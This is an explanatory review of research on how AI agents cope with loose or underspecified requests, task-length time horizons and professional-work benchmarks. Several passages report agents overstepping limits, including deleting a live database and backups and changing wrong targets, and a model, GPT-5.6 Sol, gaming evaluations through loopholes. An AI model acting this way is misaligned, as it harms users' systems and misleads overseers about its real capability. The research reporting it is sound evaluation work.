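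The harness also affected results on loose requests. With full requests, Sol did about equally well in NanoBot (83.3 per cent) and OpenClaw (84.7 per cent). With loose requests, it succeeded in 6.9 per cent of runs in NanoBot and 24.3 per cent in OpenClaw. Yet the best combination on loose requests was GLM-5.3 with NanoBot, at 30.6 per cent. How models rank on loose requests therefore depends on the harness, and results on full requests do not predict the ranking well.

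AM-Bench also includes two pairs of models from the same family, which allow a rough check on whether a stronger model handles loose requests better. Sol did better than the lighter Luna, but DeepSeek's Flash did better than the heavier Pro (24.8 against 19.5 per cent). Pro ran out of time before finishing in 17.5 per cent of the loose runs, and Flash in only 0.3 per cent, so the time limit affects the comparison for this pair.

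### What a reply is worth

Agents in AM-Bench could ask questions, but nobody answered. An agent that sensibly stopped to ask what the manager wanted therefore scored the same as one that gave up.

Huang and colleagues estimated how often agents would have succeeded if their questions had been answered. Wherever an agent had asked a question, they replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the full request. This raised success from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from 25.0 to 31.6 per cent when it was ambiguous, so missing goals went from the lower success rate to the higher. Agents asked questions more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous. An ambiguous phrase such as "a suitable summary" gives the agent something to act on, and it may not detect that it is guessing.

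The estimate is generous, because it assumes that the reply restores everything and that the agent has broken no rules before asking. Estimated success is still far below 76.5 per cent, since agents asked in fewer than a third of the runs even when the request contained no goal. For missing constraints the estimate is only 3.2 per cent, because an agent that doesn't know about a rule has no reason to ask about it.

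In LHAW (February 2026), Pu and colleagues removed details from tasks in three existing benchmarks and had a language model answer agents' questions as the user. The simulated user could see the original request but answered only questions about what was missing. On one set of 100 tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task with the full request, 47 per cent with details removed, and 78 per cent when it could ask about them. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so success rates for a single attempt would be lower.

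These numbers depend heavily on how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that Opus and two other models had already solved, so Opus's 100 per cent was guaranteed. They then deleted one or two details from each task, ran agents on the result several times, and sorted the loosened tasks by what happened. If agents always failed, the missing detail was "outcome-critical". If the results varied, the task was "divergent", and if agents always filled the gap correctly, it was "benign". A language model removed cases where the deletion had produced a different but complete task. Finally, the researchers drew a fixed mixture from what was left. Opus's results (per cent of tasks solved) were:

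| Earlier result of agents | Tasks | Details deleted | Deleted, but can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always failed | 50 | 14 | 70 |
| Varied | 30 | 73 | 77 |
| Always succeeded | 20 | 90 | 100 |
| All | 100 | 47 | 78 |

Half of the tasks were chosen because agents had failed them. If the proportions had been reversed, with 20 tasks that agents always failed and 50 that they always solved, the same success rates on each kind of task would have given Opus 70 per cent instead of 47. So the drop from 100 to 47 doesn't measure how much an ordinary omission lowers the success rate. Nobody has established how often real requests lack a detail that an agent cannot work out.

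The recovery from 14 to 70 per cent is more informative. It shows that Opus often noticed a gap that mattered, asked about it and used the reply. This did not carry over equally to other kinds of work. Averaged over the models tested on each set, the success rates (per cent) were:

| Task set | Full request | Details deleted | Deleted, but can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 96 | 44 | 73 |
| Software repair | 91 | 73 | 79 |
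| Office work | 66 | 30 | 37 |

Missing information reduced performance least on software repair, perhaps because an agent can find much of what it needs in the code. Models also differed greatly in how often they asked for clarification. On software repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of its attempts and improved from 69 to 91 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Pu and colleagues used a language model to judge the agents' questions. By its judgement, the agents asked too little in 26 per cent of the runs that contained a question, and in 48 per cent of the failed runs among them. An agent may ask about one missing detail and then guess another.

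The researchers also found that vague wording can do more harm than leaving a detail out. One task asks for sky-blue header cells and specifies the exact colour code. Deleting the detail leaves "change the background color", while a vaguer rewording asks for "a specific shade of blue". On office tasks, an agent using Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6 per cent of the tasks with deletions and 19.2 per cent of those with vague wording. The researchers suggest that vague references encourage confident but wrong assumptions. In AM-Bench, by contrast, agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous.

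### Acting on the wrong thing

An agent that guesses wrongly about a colour wastes only a few minutes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies operations on running software systems, where a wrong guess can delete a database. It mentions a 2026 incident at PocketOS, a company that car-rental businesses relied on for software. An agent that was supposed to work on a test copy of the system reportedly deleted the company's real database and its backups.

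The study used 69 tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository or restarting a service, each worded in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. For each task, the surroundings and the correct action stayed the same across wordings. A program compared the system before and after each run to see what the agent had changed. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex 5.1 mini and DeepSeek V4, running in Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode with all permission requests switched off.

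Agents changed the wrong thing or went further than they should have in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of runs, depending on the combination. An operator can use this range to estimate how often a loose request causes trouble. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 55.8 to 67.8 per cent, but according to the body of the paper, this covers only runs in which the agent acted. The higher range is therefore more useful when an operator sees that an agent has already made a change.

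Results depended most on how clearly the request identified the target. When the request named it exactly, agents were correct and stayed within bounds in 67.9 per cent of the runs in which they acted. When the request used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several candidates, this fell to 8.6 per cent, and agents changed a wrong object in 75.1 per cent. Vagueness about the action did less harm, because an agent can often work out what to do once it knows which object is meant.

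Agents asked more questions as the target became less certain, but their questions did not increase steadily as the action became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can list the candidates and ask which one the user meant, whereas it is harder to say what is missing when the whole intention is unclear. Huang and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation, since their agents asked most often when the goal was missing altogether. In that case, however, so much was missing that an agent could simply ask what the task was.

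Two features of the test make agents look worse than they might in practice. The researchers turned off the human approval that many firms require for risky commands. They also accepted only one correct action per task, so a defensible alternative could count as a mistake. The models were mostly small or inexpensive, so the test does not show whether the strongest models of 2026 would be more careful.

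### When a question is worth its cost

Asking about everything would make an agent useless. Whether a question is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent's best guess is to be wrong, $q$, on the cost of a wrong guess, $L$, on the chance that the user's reply settles the matter, $r$, and on the cost of interrupting the user, $c$. The agent should ask if

$$r\,q\,L > c$$

Suppose a manager writes "pay the Bauer invoice" and there are two unpaid invoices from Bauer. The agent is 80 per cent sure that she means the newer one. Recovering a mistaken payment would cost 200 euros, and answering a question would take 5 euros' worth of her time. If she is certain to know which invoice she means, asking avoids an expected loss of $0.2 \times 200 = 40$ euros, so the agent should ask. It should ask even if there is only a 50 per cent chance that she knows, because the expected saving of 20 euros is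 still more than the 5 euros that asking costs.

If she had written "file the Bauer invoice", the agent would be just as unsure which invoice she meant, but if moving a misfiled invoice costs 2 euros, the expected loss from guessing would be only 40 cents. The agent should then file the newer invoice and mention what it assumed, rather than ask first.

The rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that is 98 per cent confident but right only 80 per cent of the time calculates an expected loss of 4 euros and pays without asking.

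An agent also has to consider how much damage a mistake could do, but Ji and colleagues found little sign of this. Agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0 per cent when it could have spread to a shared or live system. The difference in wording between the two conditions was fairly slight, as the researchers acknowledge, but in this setting the size of the possible damage seems to have had almost no influence on whether agents went ahead.

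Agents respond better when told how disruptive an interruption would be. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that its user was a supervisor waiting to answer questions or that the user was a busy executive, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 runs, it asked the supervisor 266 questions and the executive 124. Without questions, the runs passed 39.3 per cent of the intermediate checks on average. The supervisor's answers added 25.6 points and the executive's added 16.7. The 124 questions to the executive added about 0.13 points each, and the 142 extra questions to the supervisor added about 0.06 each, so the agent seems to have kept its more useful questions when it had to ask fewer.

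How often an agent asks questions also depends on its harness. In AM-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3 per cent of loose runs with NullClaw and in 3.0 per cent with OpenClaw. Ji and colleagues saw a smaller difference between harnesses for Codex 5.1 mini, and suspect that it asks more when the harness provides a special tool for questions. Changing the harness is one of the cheaper improvements available to a firm, because it doesn't require retraining the model.

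### Finding the right question and using the answer

The calculation assumes that the agent has found the right question. *QuestBench* (2025) tested this ability with problems that lack exactly one necessary fact, asking models to identify the question that would supply it. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly in 91 and 98 per cent of cases on two sets of school mathematics problems, but in only 50 per cent on logic problems and 42 per cent on planning problems. GPT-4o scored 27 and 24 per cent on the logic and planning problems. These models are old now, but the difference between subjects makes sense, because a model has to work through a problem far enough to find where it gets stuck, and that is harder in a plan with many possible routes than in a short sum. Son and colleagues' flawed mathematics problems showed that noticing something is wrong is a different skill.

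The agent also has to use the answer it gets. Philippe Laban and colleagues studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) by splitting complete requests into pieces and revealing them over several turns. The first piece always gives the general aim, and each later piece adds a detail. The kiwi problem, for instance, might begin with "How many kiwis does Oliver have?", followed by Friday's number in one message and Saturday's in the next. By the end, the model has all the information in the original request, so a lower score would have to result from how that information was delivered. Models can get lost in such conversations, as the title indicates. One plausible danger is that a model commits to an answer before it has the details and then fails to revise it, which asking a question early would help to avoid.

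Training could improve how agents handle missing information, but the usual rewards may encourage guessing. Suppose a developer trains an agent on loose requests and gives a reward of 1 for each finished task. If guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time, it earns 0.25 on average, whereas stopping to ask a question that nobody answers earns nothing. Training will then make guessing more common. If a simulated user replies, and the reply raises the chance of success to 70 per cent, asking earns more than guessing, even without a separate reward for asking. The developer would still need to subtract something from the reward for each question, or the agent would learn to ask about everything.

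Ji and colleagues recommend rewarding agents for asking when the target or scope is unclear and for acting when it is clear. They did not test this, and Pu and colleagues leave training to future work. Some evidence supports a simpler method, which estimates how uncertain a model is about what the user means and asks only in the most doubtful cases. According to Pu and colleagues, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi found that clarifying just 10 per cent of ambiguous cases, chosen this way, doubled the gain in performance. Zhang and Choi used short tasks, such as answering questions and translating, where asking is little trouble and a mistake does no lasting damage.

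### Requests that ask for the wrong thing

Sometimes a request is complete but misguided. Someone whose icing keeps sliding off the cupcakes asks what to add to thicken it. The cakes are still warm, and the icing will stay on if they cool first, so suggesting that would help more than recommending cornflour. Asking "How thick would you like it?" would not help, because the user has misunderstood the problem.

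Programmers call it an XY problem when a user wants to achieve X, decides that Y is the way to do it, and asks only about Y. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,115 such requests. Most are synthetic, but 1,741 come from Stack Overflow and related question-and-answer sites. For these, *XYBench* could compare five models with the people who had replied.

On Stack Overflow, models mentioned a solution to the underlying problem in 59 to 71 per cent of their answers, about as often as people did (67 per cent). But models made it the main point in only 35 to 41 per cent of answers, compared with 52 to 55 per cent for people. Models also identified the user's misconception less often, in 47 to 60 per cent of answers compared with about 80 per cent for people.

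This is the only direct comparison with people in these experiments, and its design favours the people. The researchers found the discussions by searching for mentions of an XY problem, so at least one person in each had already suspected one. They kept the accepted answer and the three with the most votes, a much higher standard than the first reply from a randomly chosen programmer. They also used those same answers to work out what the user really wanted.

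The scoring may add to the gap. An answer that explains how to do Y and also recommends something better gets no credit for identifying the misconception unless it discourages Y. Language models often write long answers that cover several options, and a user could still learn what they need from such an answer.

Even so, the models seem able to recognise better answers than they give. When Yerukola and colleagues showed them two answers to a Stack Overflow question, one literal and one that corrected the misconception, the models chose the correction 71 to 84 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead told them what the user was trying to achieve, the models emphasised the better solution up to twice as often. Gemini 3.1 Pro then matched people on the two sets of questions from real sites, but the other models still mostly fell short. Even a perfect reply to a clarifying question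 would not have been enough for those models, which were told the user's aim and still devoted too much of their answers to the method the user had asked about.

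## Is it the length of a task or its messiness that defeats agents?

Agents in AM-Bench had only 300 seconds for each task, and they still failed most of the tasks whose goal or context was unclear. Much paid work is just as loosely specified but also takes hours or weeks. An agent that fails at it may have lost track of the task over many steps, or it may never have understood what the client wanted.

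METR, which evaluates AI systems, first looked at task length. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues that agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many together. If so, the time a task takes a person should predict whether an agent can do it.

### Timing people to measure machines

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a trading simulation run 30 times faster. A program scores every task.

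Skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. METR paid them extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes 30 minutes and another 120, the task counts as an hour long. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

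Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ is how long the task takes a person, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The number $h$ is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half.

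For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the curve, giving a $\beta$ of about 0.58. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The model should succeed at 71 per cent of one-hour tasks and 43 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

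The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people. It also differs from Cotra's effective horizon length, which describes training. It is an average over tasks that vary a great deal. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of new estimates, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt and another third on none. So for most of these tasks, something other than length decided the result.

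### From four minutes to more than sixteen hours

The horizon has grown very quickly. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.6 are those that Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | 12 hours |
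| Claude Mythos Preview | estimate published May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, with faster growth since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. This lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, and the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

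The individual values are much less certain than the trend. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. METR now warns that any value above 16 hours measured with these tasks is unreliable, including the one for Mythos Preview.

The human completion times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR hired were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual professionals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

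A tenfold increase in task length also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the increase in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 falls in this easier range.

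METR has since added tasks that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

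### Messier tasks of the same length

Kwa and colleagues also reviewed a sample of failed attempts. GPT-4's most common failure was repeating an action that had already failed, which it did in 12 of 31 cases. The reasoning model o1 did this in only 2 of 32 cases but gave up too early in 16, though the tasks it failed were harder overall. The researchers noticed that agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out relevant information.

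To test this impression, they scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources are limited, whether the task is novel, and whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, and they call the difference large. But success rose at a similar rate over time on messier and cleaner tasks, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

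If this pattern holds elsewhere, messiness delays agents without stopping them. Suppose an agent's horizon on messy tasks is always a quarter of its horizon on clean ones. Closing that gap takes two doublings, so if horizons double every seven months, agents would be able to complete messy tasks of any given length 14 months after clean tasks of the same length.

But METR's definition of messiness covers more than loose specification. It also includes novelty and limited resources, neither of which makes a request unclear. Speeding up a program on a small budget, on a system that keeps changing, is messy work with an exact goal. More importantly, even the messiest tasks in the study were scored automatically. They were all well defined in McCarthy's sense, so the parallel trends provide little evidence about jobs like "deal with the invoices", which have no automatic score.

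One of the paper's main authors made a similar point in a January 2026 note for METR on the limits of the measurements. The tasks are well defined and need little background knowledge, and none involves several rounds of conversation with a person. Nobody could tell from the data whether an AI system with a three-year horizon would still need the feedback a manager normally gives over that time. Simon's architect learns what the client wants partly by showing drawings, and METR's tasks contain nothing comparable.

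Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes other differences that METR lists between its tasks and real work. Agents rarely have to economise on anything, mistakes rarely have lasting consequences, and there is nobody to cooperate or compete with. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That is too dismissive, because rapid progress on precisely specified software tasks matters for the many jobs that include them. But METR has measured little of the rest of those jobs, as his list shows.

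Length also predicts success less well outside METR's tasks. According to the January note, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's success on a set of freelance programming jobs, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved. The author says he doesn't know why. When METR applied its method to tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly, a weakness that neither a shorter task nor a clearer request would remove.

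### Tests that pass bad work and reject good work

Every horizon depends on automatic scoring of which attempts succeeded. When METR instead judged agents' output as a whole in follow-up work, performance dropped substantially. A news summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), reports a similar gap for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. Maintainers of software projects rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed its tests, citing poor code quality and broken conventions. This figure is second-hand and best treated as a rough guide.

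A test can confirm that a program adds up invoices correctly, but it usually can't detect that the code duplicates something elsewhere in the project or that nobody else will be able to maintain it. Avoiding duplication and keeping code maintainable are constraints that the request leaves unstated, like the unwritten rules that agents broke in AM-Bench.

Such rejections can leave an agent with no meaningful 50 per cent horizon, rather than just a shorter one. Suppose reviewers reject half of all the work that passes its tests, however short the task. Even on the easiest tasks, where the agent passes every test, only half of its work would be acceptable, so it would not succeed more than half the time at any length. A firm might still find the accepted half useful. METR's January note describes the same problem at higher success rates, where every model's 99 per cent horizon would be zero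 if 2 per cent of the tasks were broken.

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, while a hidden standard can reduce their success at every length. If an agent often fails even on jobs that take a person two minutes, that suggests a hidden standard is the problem, and making the jobs shorter will not help much.

Automatic tests also sometimes reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems chosen in 2024 because they seemed well specified and a program could check the answers. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them and found that at least 82 (59.4 per cent) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up about 16 per cent of the full set. The share may be much lower among the other 362 problems, because OpenAI deliberately audited problems that models often failed to solve. The audit also found that leading models had seen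 some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores.

A test can reject a correct solution by checking for something the request never mentioned. For example, a user might ask for an error message when an invoice has no total. If the test checks for the words "total missing", a program that prints "no total found" fails, though either message would satisfy the user. As with the line count in AM-Bench, the test is exact about something the request left open. A benchmark can thus understate or overstate what agents can do when its tests differ from the user's actual standard.

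### Eleven hours or 270

In 2026, METR could not reliably measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model could pass tests without doing what they were meant to assess. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any other public model METR had evaluated. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them removed data from some of the most informative tasks and made the estimate too uncertain to use. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

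The formula shows how a change in marking can move the horizon 24-fold. If Sol's curve were as steep as Opus 4.5's, Sol would succeed at about 45 per cent of 16-hour tasks with a horizon of 11.3 hours, and about 84 per cent with a horizon of 270 hours. Reclassifying roughly two in five attempts on the longest tasks would therefore be enough to cause the change. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate falls to half is far beyond anything METR has timed, so the estimate depends on extending the curve.

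Counting every exploit as a failure is sensible if the aim is to measure work that a user would accept. It may still understate what the model can do, because we can't tell whether an agent that took a shortcut could have completed the task without it. Counting exploits as successes, which produces the higher figure, is worse because it credits the model with weeks of work it did not do.

Loopholes exist because the people who write a task cannot list every step they would object to. They also appear outside evaluations. Transformer reports that OpenAI analyzed coding tasks from its own employees and found that Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400. OpenAI said one cause was that the model treated whatever the user had not forbidden as allowed.

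A low rate of overstepping matters more in long jobs, because the agent has more opportunities to do it and a person is less likely to be watching. But Sol's behaviour isn't only a problem of length, since a two-minute task can also have a loophole.

### Exact jobs that take weeks

The best evidence that length alone need not defeat an agent comes from very long tasks with clear specifications. Ajeya Cotra notes that METR's data included 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She also describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a large game to another system, work that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than expected from the agents' measured time horizons.

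A compiler translates code into instructions a computer can run, and its job is unusually exact. An agent building one can compile thousands of test programs, see which ones go wrong and try again, so it gets the frequent feedback that Kwa and colleagues found agents needed. These showpiece projects show that an agent can keep going for a very long time when it can check its own progress, though they are not a random sample of long jobs.

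AM-Bench showed the reverse, that looseness can defeat an agent even on a short task. In ordinary work, length and looseness usually come together.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in its November 2026 update, reports how often agents completed real research tasks inside the company:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

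In October, doubling the length of a task lowered success by 11 percentage points. The kind of work made a much larger difference. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Length may explain some of that gap if the monitoring tasks were also shorter.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice. He estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, based on the companies' internal tasks. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's measurements gave lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

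Part of this gap probably arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to a project. On a small set of METR's own code changes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take a contractor between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. If the same ratio applied to Naam's comparison, it would leave a factor of roughly two to eight unexplained.

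This also means that METR's measure of task length partly reflects how loosely a task is specified. The contractor spends much of the extra time finding out things that the maintainer already knows, which is the missing context that agents in AM-Bench had to search for. Two tasks may both count as four hours long, one because it has many steps and the other because the person had to learn how the project works.

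Naam also argues that agents are improving much more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's figures partly support him. Fitting METR's formula to the four percentages in the table, using the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's pace. But the 80 per cent horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16, because agents got much better at long tasks but still failed at many short ones.

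This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and researchers may have delegated harder work as the agents improved. Still, one would expect the curve to flatten if length were becoming less of an obstacle while other causes of failure remained. Those causes could include vague requests, poor tools and unfamiliar kinds of work.

The open-ended tasks in METR's November update provide similar evidence. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring a single argument is a short task, so length is unlikely to explain that failure.

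Even where failures increase with length, loose specification may be the cause. Suppose a job requires one unstated decision an hour, and the agent correctly guesses what the client would want 80 per cent of the time. Its chance of finishing without a wrong guess falls from 80 per cent on a one-hour job to 17 per cent on an eight-hour job. On METR's chart this would look like an inability to work for long. Most of the effect would disappear if the agent could ask the client about each decision, or if the client had written the decisions down beforehand.

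Properly separating the two causes would require an experiment that varies both, using tasks of several lengths and giving agents either a full or a loosened request for each. Kwa and colleagues varied the length but kept every task well specified, while Huang and colleagues varied the request but gave agents only five minutes.

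## How well do agents do professional and everyday work from loose briefs?

Tests built from ordinary jobs can't show whether agents fail because a task is long or because its brief is loose, but they give some idea of how much work an employer or a private user can delegate to an agent. Two tests from October 2025 produced results that look contradictory. In one, experts judged the best model's work at least as good as a professional's on almost half the tasks. In the other, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects.

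The higher figure comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. The lower figure comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which used finished projects from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on projects that had taken experts days or weeks. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a set of office projects in which the agent has to search through emails, chat messages and documents. For *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) took more than 10 million requests that people had sent to AI assistants and grouped similar ones. Developers then used the groups to write 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or an appointment.

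| Test | What the agent gets | Who grades | Pass mark | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A detailed request, often with files | Experts, without knowing who did the work | At least as good as a professional's work | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | A freelance client's brief and files | People | Work that a reasonable client would accept | 2.5% (Manus, 2025) |
| Agents' Last Exam | An exact specification and files | Mostly programs | Full marks | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026) |
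| AA-Briefcase | A task and hundreds of files | Language models with a rubric | Every item on the rubric | 3% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
| ShellBench | About 43 words and 188 files | Mostly a language model with a rubric | Every item on the rubric | 62.5% (GPT-6 Astra, November 2026) |

The GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores are from 2025 and are a poor guide to how current agents perform. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.4, which it released in March 2026, scored 83.0 per cent on GDPval.

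GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have similar pass marks, so differences in the work probably explain most of the gap between their results. Remote Labor Index projects took freelancers about 29 hours on average, and many required animation, 3D models or architectural drawings. GDPval tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and models did best on those that take less than two.

### What the briefs leave open

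GDPval's tasks also leave relatively little open to interpretation. The experts who graded the work rated 89 per cent of the tasks as well specified and 8 per cent as underspecified. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts contain the full context, whereas in real life it often takes effort to find out what a task involves.

To test how much the detail in the prompts mattered, the researchers shortened them to 42 per cent of their original length on average. The short versions no longer specified where in the files to find particular data, how to approach the problem, or how to format the result. Experts graded GPT-5's work from these prompts as worse, and the model struggled especially to work out the context. Agents in AM-Bench and LHAW also did worse when instructions were removed. But the researchers report no results for professionals working from the short prompts,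 so the experiment doesn't show whether professionals' work would have declined less.

*Agents' Last Exam* is harder than GDPval, but not because its goals are vague. Sun and colleagues reject any task without a checkable result. They call "Design an RPG game with monsters" unsuitable and prefer asking the agent to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the two versions, though a client is much more likely to want a new game. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0 per cent in June 2026, failing mostly at long, specialised work with exact specifications.

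In AA-Briefcase and ShellBench, the missing information is mainly context. In one ShellBench task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows a bistro as open, but an email confirms someone has booked the whole place for that evening. A Thai restaurant has two branches, and the available reservation is at the more distant one. The agent can find all of this in the files, if it realises it has to look and works out which record to believe.

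Some ShellBench tasks also have constraints that a sensible assistant would observe without being told. In one, the agent uses the user's private calendar to choose a clinic appointment but must not reveal the private entry in its reply. Agents can do the work correctly and still break such constraints. Of the 26,151 runs that met all the correctness criteria, 9.9 per cent broke at least one safety criterion.

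In each of the five tests, either a professional had already delivered the work or the test's designers had already decided what a good result must contain. None of the tests has a client who, like Simon's, is still deciding what she wants.

### Why nearly right can count as failure

A model can do most of a job correctly without getting all of it right. Snorkel AI, a data company that hosts a leaderboard for *Agents' Last Exam*, reports that Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4 per cent of the available marks on version 1.1 but full marks on only 45.9 per cent of the tasks.

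Suppose a rubric has $n$ criteria and the agent meets each with probability $p$. If meeting one criterion makes it neither more nor less likely that the agent meets the others, the chance of complete success is

$$P(\text{all criteria met}) = p^n$$

An agent that meets each criterion 94 per cent of the time meets all eight on $0.94^8 = 61$ per cent of tasks, nearly GPT-6 Astra's score. Eight is close to ShellBench's median of 7.5 criteria. With 20 criteria, the same agent completes 29 per cent of tasks, and if its rate on each criterion falls to 84 per cent, it completes 3 per cent. An agent could therefore get five out of six details right and still complete just 3 per cent of tasks, as Claude Fable 5 did on AA-Briefcase.

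The formula assumes that the criteria are independent, but they probably aren't. An agent that misses an important email may fail three criteria at once, and some tasks are harder than others. Both effects concentrate failures in fewer runs, so more runs have none.

ShellBench's safety criteria give a rough check on the size of this effect. Agents met individual safety criteria 94.0 per cent of the time, and the 90 tasks with a rubric have about four such criteria each. If failures were independent, 22 per cent of runs on these tasks would fail at least one criterion, but only about 17 per cent did. Assuming independence therefore somewhat overstates the failure rate here, but it explains why a high pass rate on single criteria doesn't guarantee finished work.

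How much the complete-success rate matters to a user depends on which criterion the agent missed. In the restaurant task, agents chose the right venue in 522 of 531 runs, but only 152 runs passed. Another 331 failed solely because the answer did not name the files that supported the budget and timing. The user had asked for the file names, but the choice of venue was still right without them. In a task about freight bills, 40.3 per cent of runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment, which is a serious failure even if everything else in the report is right.

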